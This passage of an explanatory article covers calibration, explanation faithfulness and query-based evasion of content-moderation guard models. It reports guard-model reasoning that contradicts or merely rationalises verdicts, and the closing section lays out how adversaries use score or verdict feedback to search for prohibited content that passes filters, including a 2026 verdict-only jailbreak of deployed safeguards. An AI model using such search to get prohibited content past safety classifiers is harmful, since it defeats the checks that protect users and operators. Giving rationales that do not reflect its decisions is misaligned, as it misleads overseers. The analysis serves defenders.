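| 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.12. In both of the larger bins, the filter is overconfident, meaning it is right less often than its confidence implies.

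A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a filter good. If 1% of messages break the rules, a filter that allows every message with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches none of the violations.

### How well calibrated current filters are

The most detailed measurements of chatbot filters come from Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), who tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It answers with a word, so the team got a score by rescaling the probabilities it assigned to the possible answer words so that they added up to 1. All nine models could judge a chatbot's answers, and six could also judge users' prompts.

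Every model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) above 10%, which the team considers poor. WildGuard had the lowest average for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for answers, at 11.4%. ECE varied widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68.1% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most of the errors were due to overconfidence. The team plotted the confidence of four models on one dataset, and three of them made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

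Calibration was worse on prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. WildGuard still classified these well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 34.9%. An operator who looked only at the F1 score would not see that the confidence figures were unreliable.

Later work has found better calibration in some models, but no general solution. *Safety-Flag* tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found ECEs between 0.126 and 0.368. Four dedicated guard models did better, averaging 0.13 on datasets with no documented overlap with their training data. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be less sensitive to paraphrasing, which reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40% on one benchmark. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own model, LLaDA-Guard,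 the lowest in its comparison. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports 0.043 for its label-only guard. These figures come from different test sets, so they can't be used to rank the models, and in the last two cases the developers tested their own models.

None of this covers the commercial services, which Liu and colleagues excluded because their scores cannot simply be read as probabilities. The same is true of the severity score from AWS. But operators can measure what the scores mean on their own traffic. A Bedrock operator needs only a small table listing, for each of the six possible scores, the share of labelled messages that broke the rules.

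### Correcting the scores

The standard correction for overconfidence is temperature scaling. The operator divides the model's raw outputs by a number *T*, the temperature, before the model turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 pulls every probability towards the middle. With two possible answers and *T* = 3, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.68. The operator chooses the *T* that best fits a labelled sample.

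Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, but an operator has to adjust any threshold other than 0.5 to keep the filter's decisions the same. With *T* = 3, a threshold of 0.7 on the old scale corresponds to 0.57 on the new one, so leaving it at 0.7 would let more content through.

Studies differ sharply on how much temperature scaling improves a filter's calibration. In *Safety-Flag*, fitting one temperature per model reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, ECE fell from 4.3% to 1.5%. But Liu and colleagues found that average ECE on prompts fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and MD-Judge's ECE on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The results differ most likely because *Safety-Flag* fitted each temperature on half of its items and tested it on the other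 half, while Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small dataset and applied it to all the others. *Safety-Flag* also tested general-purpose models, which may have had more overconfidence to remove. The comparison suggests fitting the temperature on a sample of the traffic that the operator's filter will handle.

Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, a method that needs no labels. It measures a model's bias on a prompt with no content, then corrects for it. Given a single space as the prompt, WildGuard put the probability of "safe" at 99.5%, and one version of another guard, Aegis, put it at 29.4%. On prompts, the correction lowered ECE for five of the six models, mostly by a few points or less, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

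Both corrections require access to the model's raw outputs or probabilities. Operators of closed filters usually have neither.

### When a badly calibrated score is still useful

The website's invented filter is badly calibrated. Of the 205 requests that scored at least 0.5 but less than 0.7, only seven, or 3.4%, broke the rules. The scores still ranked requests usefully, since 46% of those scoring 0.7 or above broke the rules, compared with less than 0.1% of those below 0.5. The website needed only this ranking to choose a threshold, because it could use its own labels to count the errors each threshold would cause.

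Ranking items by confidence is also enough to decide what people should review first. *Safety-Flag* simulated sending the half of the items with the lowest confidence to human reviewers and measured the model's error rate on the other half. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, although the model was overconfident. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but its error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%. Temperature scaling could not have improved either result, because it does not change the order of the items.

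*CorrectGuard* (2026) also found good ranking but poor calibration in models that estimate whether another filter's decision is correct. On datasets unlike those used for training, the models were still good at ranking correct decisions above wrong ones. But the lowest expected calibration error was 0.206, meaning that confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points on average.

Scores are misleading when an operator uses them as probabilities in a calculation. Suppose the website considers one miss as bad as 28 wrongful blocks. If *p* is the true probability of a violation, allowing the request has an expected harm of 28*p* and blocking it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Blocking does less expected harm when *p* is above 1/29, or about 3.4%. This rule works for true probabilities, but if the website applied it to its filter's scores, it would set the threshold at 0.034 instead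 of between 0.5 and 0.7, and would block many more acceptable requests.

A score that is well calibrated on a benchmark can be far off in practice. *Safety-Flag* uses roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign items. On such a set, a calibrated score of 0.8 means that four in five messages with that score are harmful. If only 1% of real traffic is harmful, and the filter otherwise behaves the same, about 4% of messages with that score are harmful. An operator who knows how common violations are can correct for this, but one who relies on the published calibration will overestimate the probability that such a message is harmful by a factor of about twenty.

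Acting automatically on high scores is also risky because guard models can be wrong with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* counted the errors guard models made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models in the comparison, made considerably more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. Human reviewers would miss them if they saw only uncertain cases. *Safety-Flag* found an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, whose ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. The model flagged 85% of the benign items, often with high confidence.

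Scores sometimes fail to rank messages usefully. The reasoning filter described earlier gave almost every message a score of zero or one, so operators could hardly rank the messages within each group. A single ranking can also fail when it mixes different kinds of traffic. Jinno found that Bedrock can score an insult lower in Japanese than in English, so a review queue sorted by score may put an English message far ahead of an equally offensive Japanese one.

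Scores for a chatbot's answers have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues replaced each answer with a single space and had Llama Guard 3 score the result. On average, it gave these empty answers a 62.9% probability of being safe after harmless prompts, but only 16.4% after harmful ones. A high risk score for an answer may therefore mostly reflect the prompt, so an operator has to read the answer to know whether the chatbot misbehaved.

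### Checking again after a change

A threshold that worked in the trial can stop working if the provider upgrades the classifier, users begin to ask about different things, or the operator replaces the chatbot. Liu and colleagues grouped answers by the model that wrote them and found that WildGuard's expected calibration error ranged from 9.2% on answers from Qwen to 37.3% on answers from Koala. A new chatbot can therefore make the scores less reliable even if the filter doesn't change.

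Microsoft tells operators to repeat their measurements after every change to a guardrail. Operators can more easily miss changes they didn't make, but the share of blocked traffic gives an early sign and takes no extra work to collect. At a threshold of 0.7, the writing website blocked 184 of 10,000 requests, or 1.8%. If that share rose to 4%, the website could run its old labelled requests through the filter again. Different scores would mean that the filter had changed. If the scores were the same, the traffic must have changed, and the moderators would need to label a new sample to find out whether the extra blocks were correct.

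## Whether explanations describe the real reason for a decision

An explanation helps an operator correct a filter only if it identifies what caused the decision. Suppose the novelist sends the writing website another request: "Mara kills the lights and shoots the guard a warning look. Can you make this tenser?" Nobody in the scene gets hurt, but the filter scores the message 0.74 for violence, above the website's threshold of 0.7. The score alone doesn't show why the filter mistook two figures of speech for violence.

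### Five explanations of one wrong block

The table shows five kinds of explanation a filter could attach to this decision. All the outputs are invented, and the first kind requires a filter with rules.

| Kind | How a system produces it | What the website might see |
|---|---|---|
| Matched rule or phrase | Compares the text with a list and records the entry that matched | Matched the pattern "shoots the guard" |
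| Highlighted words | Estimates how much each word adds to the score | "shoots" 0.29, "guard" 0.16, "kills" 0.03 |
| Counterfactual | Tries small edits until one changes the verdict | Would pass with "gives" in place of "shoots" |
| Fixed sentence | Looks up the sentence stored for the category | "This message contains violence." |
| Written rationale | A language model acting as the filter writes it | "A character kills someone, which the policy on violence prohibits." |

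If a rule alone blocked the message, that rule is the cause, and the website can narrow or delete it. SpamAssassin's list of tests works almost this way, and so does Bedrock when it returns the operator's own pattern.

Highlighted words come from feature attribution, which divides a score among the parts of a text. The simplest method removes one word at a time and records how far the score falls. For this 16-word message, that takes 17 runs of the filter, including one on the full text. Two common methods are LIME, which scores many copies of the text with random words missing and fits a weighted sum to the results, and SHAP, which averages each word's effect over many combinations of the other words. Some filters instead learn to label suspicious words directly, so their highlights are a second prediction that can be wrong even when the verdict is right.

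A counterfactual is the smallest change to a message that would alter the verdict. A program finds it by running the filter on edited versions, so the website knows that the suggested edit works. But the edit doesn't have to involve the main cause of the verdict. The message is only 0.04 above the threshold, so changing "warning" to "quick" might lower the score enough to change the verdict.

The fixed sentence adds nothing to the category. It would be the same for a real threat.

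The written rationale gives the most detail, but here it is wrong about the scene, since Mara kills only the lights. If the filter misread the phrase that way, the rationale reveals the mistake, but if the filter was reacting to "shoots", the rationale would lead the website's operators to investigate the wrong word.

### Testing an explanation against the filter

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the decision, and plausible if it convinces a reader. The rationale about killing is plausible because "kills" is an alarming word. To find out whether it is faithful, someone has to change the message and see how the filter responds, because reading the rationale more carefully won't show this.

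Researchers do this with a deletion test. For the novelist's message, it has five steps:

1. Run the filter on the full message and record the score, 0.74.
2. Rank the words by the importance that the explanation gives them.
3. Mask the top word and run the filter again, then mask the top two, and so on.
4. Do the same with words picked at random, since masking almost any word can shift the score a little.
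5. Compare the drops. If the explanation is faithful, its top words should lower the score much more than the random ones.

Suppose masking "shoots" lowers the score to 0.45, masking "kills" lowers it to 0.71, and masking a random word lowers it to 0.72 on average. An explanation that ranks "shoots" first passes the test, and one that ranks "kills" first fails. The website can check the written rationale in the same way. The message is still blocked without "kills", so the supposed killing cannot be the main reason for the block.

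*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports a deletion test on LEG, a filter that classifies a prompt and labels the words that make it unsafe. The team masked the one, two or three words that LEG had most confidently labelled unsafe, and LEG's classification got worse with each additional word masked. This is good evidence that the words LEG highlights usually affect its decisions. But the result is an average over many prompts, so an operator investigating one wrong block would have to repeat the test on that message.

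Deletion tests also have weaknesses. If either of two words is enough to block a message, masking one leaves the score high even though both matter. A sentence with gaps may be unlike anything in the filter's training data, so part of any drop in the score may come from the gaps rather than the missing word.

### What reasoning filters return

Filters that write out their reasoning have become common since 2025. The best documented is gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models from OpenAI. The operator supplies a written policy with each request, and the model applies it to the content. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares the smaller model with other filters and describes its output as two channels, "thought" for the reasoning and "final" for the answer.

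DynaGuard, another guard model, receives a numbered list of rules. When the operator asks for reasoning, it writes a few sentences about each rule before it answers PASS or FAIL, according to the prompt reproduced in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of filters that follow a written policy. The writing website would at least learn which rule the model had applied to the novelist.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and earned credit for a text only if it applied all of them correctly. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts, the smaller one on 43.6%, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking on 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal moderation model on 52.2%. These figures understate how accurately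 the models apply individual policies. For example, a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right for only 47% of texts.

On OpenAI's public moderation dataset from 2022, both model sizes had an F1 score of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

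*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares GuardReasoner, an open model that reasons before its verdict, with filters that return only labels. The larger GuardReasoner averaged an F1 score of 80.8% on prompts and 81.2% on answers, while WildGuard, one of the best label-only models, averaged 77.7% and 78.0%. But the two also differ in their base models and training data.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) isolated the effect of written reasoning by training the same small Llama model twice on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. The average F1 score was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. On a second base model, T5, leaving out the reasoning raised the average F1 score from 73.0% to 80.0%. Na's label-only filter, LeanGuard, reached 82.9% with about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning filter.

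Operators of such filters may therefore be spending extra compute on explanations that don't improve accuracy. Na tested only small models that had learned to reason from examples, so the result may not hold for gpt-oss-safeguard. Na also expects reasoning to help more with policies that need several steps to apply, which current benchmarks rarely include.

### Whether the written reasons match the verdicts

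OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says developers can review the model's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. But the technical report warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the operator's policy. OpenAI gives no figure for how often this happens. The company deliberately did not train the reasoning itself. Such training could have made the text tidier, and so more plausible, without making it more faithful to how the model decides.

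Na looked for signs that the reasoning filter reaches its verdict before it writes its reasons. When the filter regenerated its reasoning several times for the same input, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple detector to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The detector's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end.

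Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a decision the model has already made. The results fit that account, but they don't prove that the reasons are false. A filter that reasons well would also reach the same verdict each time, and it could have settled on that verdict early for the same reason it later writes down. A more direct test would be to alter the reasoning and check whether the verdict changes to match.

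Sometimes a filter's stated reasons contradict its verdict. Wang and colleagues found cases of what they call under-enforcement, where the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement, where the rationale describes acceptable content but the verdict is "unsafe". It would be over-enforcement if the filter correctly explained that both of the novelist's phrases were figures of speech and then blocked the message anyway. The website could spot that contradiction by reading the output, and would know that the fault lay in the last step.

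ConsisGuard, Wang and colleagues' filter, had fewer disagreements of both kinds. Evaluator models scored how well each rationale applied the policy and supported the verdict, on what appears to be a ten-point scale. Training raised the average for prompts from 8.02 to 9.39. The same untrained model scored 8.39 in another of the team's comparisons, so small differences in this score mean little. A version trained with a standard preference method scored higher than ConsisGuard for consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but about a point lower on F1, so better-matched reasons don't guarantee better decisions.

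A filter's reasons can also agree with its verdict without describing how it reached that verdict. Wang and colleagues took their training rationales from a teacher model that had already seen the correct verdict. A filter trained on such examples may learn to write reasons that fit a verdict, whatever produced it. The team tried to counter this with a second training stage that links the model's internal activity while it reasons to its activity while it decides.

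Some newer filters separate deciding from explaining. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a filter that reasons in internal vectors instead of words, with a separate decoder that writes explanations for auditors. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes LR-Guard, which reconstructs its reasoning only on request. The reconstructions scored 0.83 to 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the reasoning of LR-Guard's teacher model. These scores measure how closely LR-Guard imitates its teacher, but its own reasons may be different. LR-Guard also names the words that make a prompt unsafe, which an operator can check with a deletion test.

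*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a language model's explanations made its behaviour easier to predict and contained information about its criteria that its inputs and outputs alone did not reveal. But some explanations were highly misleading and led to wrong predictions. An operator can't identify the misleading ones by how well they read. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), 18 annotators rated a hate-speech detector's explanations. When the detector had misclassified a text, its explanation scored lower for content but often still read fluently. Some annotators also said that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

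### What explanations do for human moderators

Many operators send uncertain cases to people, who see the filter's explanation next to the content. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested such explanations with 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts for hate speech: 800 with no explanation, 800 with a general paragraph from the policy, and 800 with phrases tagged, for example, as the target or a dehumanising comparison. To imitate a filter's errors, the team made 10% of the posts harmless and gave another 10% wrong explanations.

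Later studies used people who were not professional moderators. In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) had 100 crowdworkers each judge about 63 posts for hate speech. Some saw highlights on phrases that expressed a hateful intent, such as a threat, while others saw random highlights or none. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each one broke. One group saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, a second saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no help. The researchers planted one wrong suggestion for each person who had AI help.

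| Study | Explanation | Accuracy | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | General policy paragraph | No significant change | No significant change from about 18 s |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Tagged phrases | No significant change | 1.34 s (7.4%) faster |
| Carvallo and colleagues | None | 67% | 27.0 s |
| Carvallo and colleagues | Intent highlights | 79% | 33.3 s |
| Carvallo and colleagues | Random intent highlights | 66% | 38.3 s |
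| Sekwenz and colleagues | One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% if the AI was right, 46.0% if wrong | 204 s (median, AI right) |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Arguments for and against | 82.0% if the AI was right, 74.0% if wrong | 236 s (median, AI right) |

The Snapchat moderators gained speed only from explanations tied to the post in front of them. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the general paragraphs only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored them. With the tags, 36% of the moderators were significantly faster and 12% were slower. All the slower ones had started with the tagged posts, when they were still getting used to the material. A real filter would probably deliver less than the 7.4% gain, because most of the tags came from human annotators and the best model then available for producing them had an F1 score of only 53%.

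Crowdworkers gained more accuracy from the highlights, but they took longer. Random highlights slowed them even more and brought no benefit, so the improvement came from the content of the highlights. Carvallo and colleagues also showed some participants the classifier's confidence. These participants rated it 3.08 out of 5 when it was real and 3.12 when it was random, which suggests that they could not tell the difference.

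Sekwenz and colleagues found the greatest harm from a wrong explanation. Wrong suggestions misled people most when the suggested law was close to the right one. The arguments for and against misled people much less, although they took longer to use and also favoured the wrong law in those cases. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases, the expected accuracy is 86.7*q* + 46.0(1 − *q*) with a single suggestion and 82.0*q* + 74.0(1 − *q*) with arguments on both sides. The single suggestion gives higher expected accuracy only when *q* is above about 86%. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the difference when the AI was right was not statistically significant.

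Research on other tasks has found similar effects. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw a model's reasoning accepted more of its answers as correct, and people misplaced their trust least when they saw arguments on both sides. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI, mostly when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. But the Snapchat moderators were no less accurate on posts with wrong explanations, perhaps because they knew their policy well.

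An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment that replaced LIME and SHAP explanations with versions altered to steer people towards better decisions. Accuracy rose significantly in three of the tasks but did not change significantly when people judged toxic comments, where they were already right more than 80% of the time. Carvallo's highlights came from a separate tagging model and showed what might make a post hateful, which isn't necessarily what a filter reacted to. Such highlights can help a moderator judge a post, but an operator who uses them to repair the filter may change the wrong thing.

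### From an explanation to a correction

For the writing website, the matched rule is the safest guide to a repair because it caused the decision. Counterfactuals and feature-attribution highlights are also useful, since both come from running the filter on altered text. In the example, both point to "shoots", so the website's operators can check whether the filter makes the same mistake on other harmless uses of the word. A single counterfactual is weaker evidence when the score is close to the threshold, as it is here.

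The fixed sentence points only to the violence threshold, and raising that would let some real threats through along with the novelist.

The written rationale could do more damage. An operator who believed it might add an exception for "kills the lights", and the message would still score about 0.71 and stay blocked. With a filter like gpt-oss-safeguard, however, the operator can easily test a rationale by editing the policy. If adding a sentence that permits figures of speech changes the verdict, the edit has worked for this message, whether or not the rationale was faithful. The operator should then run the new policy on the website's labelled log to check that it doesn't let through real threats that the old policy blocked.

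When a filter returns only a verdict, an operator can still mask words and see whether the verdict changes. For example, the novelist's message is still blocked when "kills" is masked but passes when "shoots" is masked.

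## How feedback shortens the search for content that passes

The writing website could trace a wrong block to a single word by masking words and watching the filter's response. An adversary with a prohibited message can use the same kind of test to search for a version that passes and still serves its purpose. Each query tests one version, and the response helps the adversary choose the next. The search usually takes fewer queries when each response reveals more.

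### One message under three kinds of feedback

Suppose a message scores 0.90 against a threshold of 0.50, and the adversary has thought of twelve possible edits. Eight would each lower the score by 0.06 and four would each raise it by 0.06, but the adversary doesn't know which are which. Making seven of the edits that lower the score and none that raise it brings the score to 0.48, so the message passes. The table shows what the adversary would see at three points along the way if the filter's levels change at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

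| The filter returns | After one helpful edit | After three | After seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Levels | High | Medium | Low |
| Verdicts | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

With scores, the adversary can test each of the twelve edits alone, using one query per edit, and see whether it helps. The adversary then combines the eight helpful edits in a thirteenth query, which passes.

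If the filter returns only a verdict, all twelve of those trials come back as "blocked", because the verdict doesn't change until the score has fallen by more than 0.40. Only 13 of the 4,096 possible combinations of the twelve edits pass, so an adversary who guessed blindly would need about 300 queries on average.

Levels fall in between. About two in five of the combinations score below 0.75, so the adversary soon sees the level drop from high to medium, but the drop doesn't show which edits caused it. If each level covers a range *w* and an edit moves the score by a smaller amount *d*, the probability that the edit changes the level is about *d*/*w*. Here that is 0.06/0.25, or 24%. The other three quarters of such edits don't change the reported level, whether they helped or not.

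The example somewhat overstates how much scores help an adversary, because the effects of its edits add up. In a neural filter, two edits that help separately may do nothing together, so the adversary has to keep checking their combined effect. It also understates how much verdicts help, because it assumes blind guessing, and few adversaries guess blindly. Researchers have studied since 2005 how much better adversaries can do with verdicts alone.

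### The cheapest message that passes

The hard part of getting past a filter is keeping most of the original message, since anyone can pass by sending something harmless. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) formulated this problem mathematically, with spam as their main example. They represent a message as a list of *n* features, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, where a feature might be 1 if a certain word appears and 0 if it doesn't. The adversary starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and can submit any other list of features and see the filter's verdict.

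Each change to the message costs the adversary something. Lowd and Meek write the total cost as

*a*(*x*) = Σ *a*ᵢ |*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *b* is the message the adversary would most like to send and *a*ᵢ is the price of changing feature *i*. For a spammer, removing the product's name costs more than removing almost any other word. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter allows. The adversary's aim is to find a message at that cost, or at most *k* times as expensive.

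In this theory, a type of filter is vulnerable if some method always achieves the aim with a number of queries that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, *n*, and the lengths of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. Otherwise, the number of queries often grows exponentially. With 100 features, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

The result depends as much on the adversary's standards as on the filter. An adversary who found every allowed message equally useful could send the one they started with, without making any queries.

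Lowd and Meek's main results concern linear filters, which add up the weights of a message's features and compare the total with a threshold, much as SpamAssassin does with its points. If the features can take any value, an adversary who sees only verdicts can get as close to the minimal cost as they like with polynomially many queries. For yes-or-no features such as words, the guarantee is weaker. If every change has the same cost, the adversary can always find a message with at most twice the minimal cost.

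The same paper proves that working out whether a word can ever affect a linear filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An adversary can therefore evade such a filter with little effort without fully understanding it.

Some filters resist this kind of search. For example, a filter might allow only two messages, the one the adversary already has and another that suits the adversary much better. Every other query would return "blocked", so the adversary could find the better message only by luck or by trying exponentially many possibilities. No one could use such a filter on real traffic, but it shows that verdicts alone don't always lead to the message that suits the adversary best.

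### Beyond linear filters

In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to the larger family of convex-inducing filters, in which either the blocked messages or the allowed messages form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both sets are convex for a linear filter, and the allowed set is convex for an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

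The writing website's filter would also belong to this family if each of its category scores were linear. A message passes only if all three scores are below their thresholds, and the region that satisfies several linear limits is convex.

The number of queries depends on which set is convex and on how the adversary measures cost. It also depends on *L*, the number of times the adversary must narrow the gap between a cost known to be too low and a cost known to be sufficient:

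*L* = ⌈log₂(log₂ *G* / log₂(1 + *ε*))⌉,

where *G* is the ratio of the two costs at the start, *ε* is the accepted margin above the minimum, and the brackets mean rounding up. If *G* is 100 and the adversary accepts a cost 10% above the minimum, *L* is 6. The table applies Nelson and colleagues' results to a filter with *D* = 1,000 features under those conditions.

| Convex set | How costs combine | Queries | With 1,000 features |
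|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked messages | Added up | At least *D* | 1,000 |
| Blocked messages | Added up | At most 2*DL* | 12,000 |
| Allowed messages | Added up | Roughly *D*⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Blocked messages | Straight-line distance | At least *α*^((*D* − 2)/2), with *α* = (1 + *ε*)²/((1 + *ε*)² − 1) | More than 10³⁷⁹ |

The first limit holds for any method because too few queries leave at least one direction untested, and the adversary's best passing message could lie in that direction.

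The search in the third row is polynomial and therefore efficient in theory, but at a thousand queries per second it would take more than 30,000 years. The estimate leaves out constants and logarithmic terms, and it covers every filter with a convex set of allowed messages, including ones far more complicated than the website's. If the website's filter also reported which category caused each block, the adversary could study each linear boundary separately, and the much lower figures for linear filters would apply.

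The huge number in the last row should reassure defenders less than it seems to, because it applies only when the adversary measures the total change as straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and wants that distance to be nearly minimal. An adversary who accepts about 32 times the minimal distance (√*D*) again needs only thousands of queries. Nelson and colleagues also consider the sum of the individual changes a more natural measure for edits to an email, and the second row gives the number of queries for that measure.

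The theory also covers features that an adversary cannot alter, such as the sender's IP address in the earlier example. It assigns these features an infinite cost, and the search leaves them out. They don't add to the number of queries, but they can raise the minimum cost of a passing message or leave no message that passes.

Evasion needs only one message that passes, and none of these searches produces a copy of the filter. Copying a filter with an arbitrary convex boundary, a form of model extraction, can take exponentially many queries.

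### Scores and verdicts in numbers

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out in *Classifier Evasion* that *D* + 1 queries are enough to recover an entire linear filter if it reveals exact scores. The filter has *D* weights and one constant, and each score supplies one equation, so *D* + 1 well-chosen queries determine all of them. The adversary can then work out the smallest change that would get any message past the filter, without sending another query.

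Lowd and Meek used a simulation to measure how much effort the search takes when the feedback is a verdict. They trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate: a naive Bayes filter, a common type at the time, and a maximum entropy filter, which gave large weights to more of its features. Both flagged 10% of legitimate mail in the test set. The simulated adversary could change only words from a fixed list and ran 1,000 searches for each combination of filter and list.

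The table compares their results with the number of queries that exact scores would require under the *D* + 1 formula, where *D* counts only the words on the list and the rest of the message stays fixed.

| Words the adversary can change | Filter | Verdict queries, median | Verdict queries, highest | Score queries, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23,001 |
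| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 646,000 | 23,001 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 656,000 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 95,000 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 755,000 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 78,000 | 1,001 |

The median search with verdicts took between 5 and 25 times as many queries as a search with scores would. The unluckiest searches took up to about 750 times as many. Scores would also be more useful to the adversary, who could reuse the recovered weights for every later message, while each search with verdicts produced one disguised message.

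These ratios are rough. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to save queries, and they note that knowledge of the subject can reduce the number considerably. An adversary with scores could also save queries by stopping before learning every weight. But the formula assumes exact scores. If the scores were rounded, the adversary would recover the weights only approximately or need more queries.

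More than half of the disguised messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the true minimum, and the worst needed 50% more, while the theory allows up to 100% more. The median number of changed words was between 10 and 12 for the maximum entropy filter and between 23 and 34 for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter's large weights. If a filter relies heavily on some words, an adversary who finds them can pass with fewer changes and a shorter search.

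But in 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the search never got started because the adversary found no single word that changed the verdict. The medians exclude these runs. Lowd and Meek expected that a real adversary could have started again with a different pair of messages or changed other parts, such as the subject line.

Those numbers come from a simulation with filters that are now more than twenty years old. The newest comparable figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an attack using only the filters' verdicts got past two deployed safeguards, after about 660,000 and 800,000 queries on accounts exempt from bans.

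### Where real filters depart from the theory

Lowd and Meek assume an adversary who knows which features the filter uses and can submit any combination of them. In practice, the adversary has to submit real messages. Nelson and colleagues note that some combinations of features match no possible email, while many different emails can share one combination. An adversary may therefore be unable to write a message with the combination they want to test. Writing one is even harder with a neural filter, because its internal features are not a list of words that anyone could guess.

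The filter in the theory also never changes and always gives the same answer to the same message. A real filter may change while the adversary is searching. *Classifier Evasion* left open whether a filter that learns from the queries is safer. If the provider labels everything an adversary sends as prohibited, the filter may learn to block harmless messages too, so the adversary does damage without getting anything past it. Nelson and colleagues also did not know whether a filter that answers partly at random provably takes more queries to evade, although each answer reveals less.

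Other assumptions fit current filters better than they fitted mail servers. In 2005, a spammer had to open a test account, send mail to it and see what arrived, an example used in both papers by Nelson and colleagues. Today, a moderation service immediately answers each query from a developer account. However, the theory assumes unlimited queries, and providers can ban accounts and monitor traffic.

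The largest gap is that neither the messages a neural filter blocks nor those it allows are guaranteed to form a convex set. The allowed messages may form many separate regions, some very close to the prohibited message. Nelson and colleagues expect that, for such filters in general, no method can guarantee finding an allowed message almost as close as possible to the prohibited one, unless it exploits something about how the filters are built. But an adversary does not need this guarantee and can stop at the first allowed message that suits them. The theory therefore leaves open how many queries it takes to evade a neural filter.

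Cost is also harder to define for text than the formula suggests. The formula gives every change a fixed weight and adds up the weights, but a single "not" can reverse a message, and ten changes of spelling may leave its meaning intact. The filter reports whether a version passed, but someone has to judge separately whether each promising version still serves its purpose. A count of queries doesn't include this work.

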